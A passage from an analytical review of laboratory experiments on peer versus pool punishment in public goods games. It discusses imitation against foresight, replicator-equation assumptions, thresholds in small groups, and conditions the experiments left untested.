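Players whose strategy was not the best kept it about half the time, so imitation was much weaker than in models where people always copy whoever earns more. In 838 cases, about 8 per cent of all the decisions counted, players switched to a strategy that was not earning more. If these switches were random trials, they were far more common than assumed in the finite-population calculations. The slow decline of the peer game and the stability of the pool in Vienna fit Sigmund and colleagues' simulations, in which a pool with second-order fines survives far more random trials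 than peer punishment does.

The data are inconclusive on whether the probability of copying increases linearly with the payoff difference, as the derivation of the replicator equation requires. Zhang and colleagues find that players adopt a strategy exponentially less often as the gap between its payoff and the best payoff grows. But the equation depends on the gap between the strategy's payoff and the player's own.

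A test of imitation also needs cases in which players who copy others would choose differently from players who reason ahead. Both would join a pool with second-order fines, the first because they see its members earning more and the second because they expect it to work. The short decision time and the list of payoffs favoured copying by design.

Some behaviour does point to foresight. About a third of the players in Vienna chose the pool game in the first round that counted, before their new group had produced any payoffs to copy. In Kiel, every group played the first block under second-order fines, and most players paid the tax. In the rounds of the second block without such fines, only 9 per cent paid. Under pure imitation, payments would have declined gradually as a few people stopped and others noticed that they earned more. Players who read in the instructions that nobody would fine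 non-payers could stop at once. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu left the final round out of their analysis because players knew it was the last and might behave differently.

### What small groups leave untested

Punishment pools are much easier to start in small groups. With second-order fines and Traulsen and colleagues' payoffs, once one member of a group of five pays into the pool, the other four gain by paying too. Each would otherwise lose €1 to the first payer's fine, while paying the fee costs a cooperator €0.50, and paying the fee and contributing costs a defector €0.69. In the replicator equation with the same payoffs and no option to stay out, punishers can beat defectors only once 17 per cent of the population pays. One person in a group of five is 20 per cent, but no experiment has tested whether a large population could reach the threshold.

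The experiments also test the condition for a stable pool only far from its boundary, because both compared no second-order fine with a full one. Traulsen and colleagues' payoffs imply that a pool should resist cooperators as long as the second-order fine is more than an eighth of the fine on defectors. In a pool game with 13 players, Zhang and colleagues' payoffs imply a limit of about a twenty-fifth. Comparing fines just above and just below the limit would be a sharper test, as would ending second-order fines once a pool is well funded and then continuing the game for many rounds.

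In fixed groups, even a selfish player can gain by paying into the punishment pool, because the players it deters from free-riding stay in the group and contribute in later rounds. Random groups in a very large population offer no such return. Zhang and colleagues' design also differs from the models in that players who chose different games never met. Pool punishers therefore could not fine peer punishers, which is how they keep peer punishers out in the models. Peer punishment in Vienna declined slowly instead of losing to the pool.

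Zhang and colleagues excluded retaliation, antisocial punishment, bribery and communication from their comparison of peer and pool punishment. They note that retaliation can lead to costly feuds among peer punishers, and that its absence may explain why peer punishment did reasonably well in this and similar experiments. A corrupt authority would similarly make pool punishment perform worse.
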